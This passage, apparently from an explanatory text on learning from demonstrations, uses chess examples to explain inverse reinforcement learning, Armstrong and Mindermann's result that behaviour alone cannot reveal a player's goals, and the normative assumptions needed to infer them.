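Joshi and colleagues also show that the usual training method for behavioural cloning can fail in this setting. Their result guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the demonstrator. A chess program trained this way could play about as well as a master without playing like one, so it would be a poor substitute for Maia.

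### What the player wanted

A marking scheme amounts to a goal, which raises the question of whether a program could work out a player's goal from her moves. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, in 2000. The program receives the behaviour and has to find rewards that would explain it, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose a player can take a pawn now or wait one move and take a knight, and she waits. Let the captures be worth p and k to her, and let a reward one move later count for 0.9 as much. If she chose the better option, then

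0.9k ≥ p.

The values p = 1 and k = 3 fit, but so do p = 1 and k = 2. Setting both to zero also fits, because waiting is then as good as anything else. Ng and Russell showed that, in general, each decision rules out some rewards but leaves many, always including a reward of zero everywhere. They suggested choosing the reward that makes the player's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This is an inductive bias, and the player's actual goal may be different.

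More varied decisions can help. Suppose a win is worth 1 to her and a loss 0, and we want to know how much a draw is worth. If she accepts a guaranteed draw over a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, a draw is worth at least 0.6. If she turns down a guaranteed draw for an 80% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing, it is worth at most 0.8. These limits hold only if she chooses well.

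### The same moves, different goals

Real players make mistakes, so a program has to infer their goals and their methods of choosing at the same time. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that observing behaviour isn't enough to separate the two. Suppose draws are impossible and a player has four moves, which give her a 60%, 50%, 30% and 10% chance of winning. If she plays the second move, at least five explanations fit her choice.

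| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Picks the second-best move for her goal |
| To lose | Picks the second-worst move for her goal |
| To play exactly this move | Picks the best move for her goal |
| To avoid exactly this move | Picks the worst move for her goal |
| Nothing | Plays this move out of habit |

A player who makes the best move might be trying to win, but she could also want to lose and always choose the worst move for that goal. Everything she would do in every possible position can be explained in the same ways, so even a complete and endless record of her moves wouldn't show what she wants.

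Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation. "She wants to win and looks two moves ahead" seems much simpler than a list of all the moves she wants to play, but any program that works out her moves from the sensible explanation also describes those moves. With a short extra instruction, the same program can define the goal of a perfect player who wants exactly those moves. The player who wants to lose needs only two reversals, one of the goal and one of the method of choosing. A general preference for simplicity therefore can't favour the sensible explanation by more than a small fixed amount, and it may favour one of the others.

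We can still be confident that most chess players want to win, but that confidence comes partly from knowledge that isn't in the moves, such as what people are like and why they play games.

### Assumptions that narrow the answer

A common assumption is that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. For example, the probability of a move might be proportional to e^(βv), where v is the move's value to the player and β measures her skill. If she plays one move twice as often as another, the difference in their values multiplied by β is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the goal is to win and the first move gives her a 0.1 higher chance of winning than the second, β must be about 6.9. If we know β instead, we can work out the difference in value.

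We can infer only the product of a player's skill (β) and goal (the values assigned to moves) from the moves, so we have to get one of the two from somewhere else. Chess ratings work because everyone assumes the goal is to win. Even the sign of β depends on an assumption, because reversing the signs of both β and every value gives exactly the same probabilities.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program can't infer goals from behaviour without assumptions that connect the two, which they call *normative assumptions*. Other kinds of evidence don't remove the need for them. Hardly any player resigns on the first move, which suggests that players don't want to lose. But a player who wanted to lose and always chose what was worst for her goal would also avoid resigning. If we asked her what she wanted, her answer would be more behaviour, and using it would require the assumption that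 people usually tell the truth about what they want.

Recent results on identifiability also depend on assumptions. In the 2026 studies of noisy experts and unlabelled videos, these concerned how often an expert slips and how much the demonstrators differ. To infer an expert's goals, *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (Wang, Zhang and Ringh, 2025) assumes that the expert acts optimally, that the learner knows how actions change the system, and that the expert's costs are a weighted sum of known features. With enough recordings, the method finds costs that make the expert's actions optimal, and it finds the true weights if only one set fits.

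Often more than one cost function fits an expert's choices. If the cost of an action a is either a² or a⁴, a = 0 minimises both, so we could not tell which cost applied by watching an expert who always chose zero. Wang and colleagues leave it to future research to determine when the costs are identifiable. In simulations of balancing an upright pendulum, controllers based on their inferred costs still coped better than behavioural cloning with distribution shift and with errors in the model of the pendulum.
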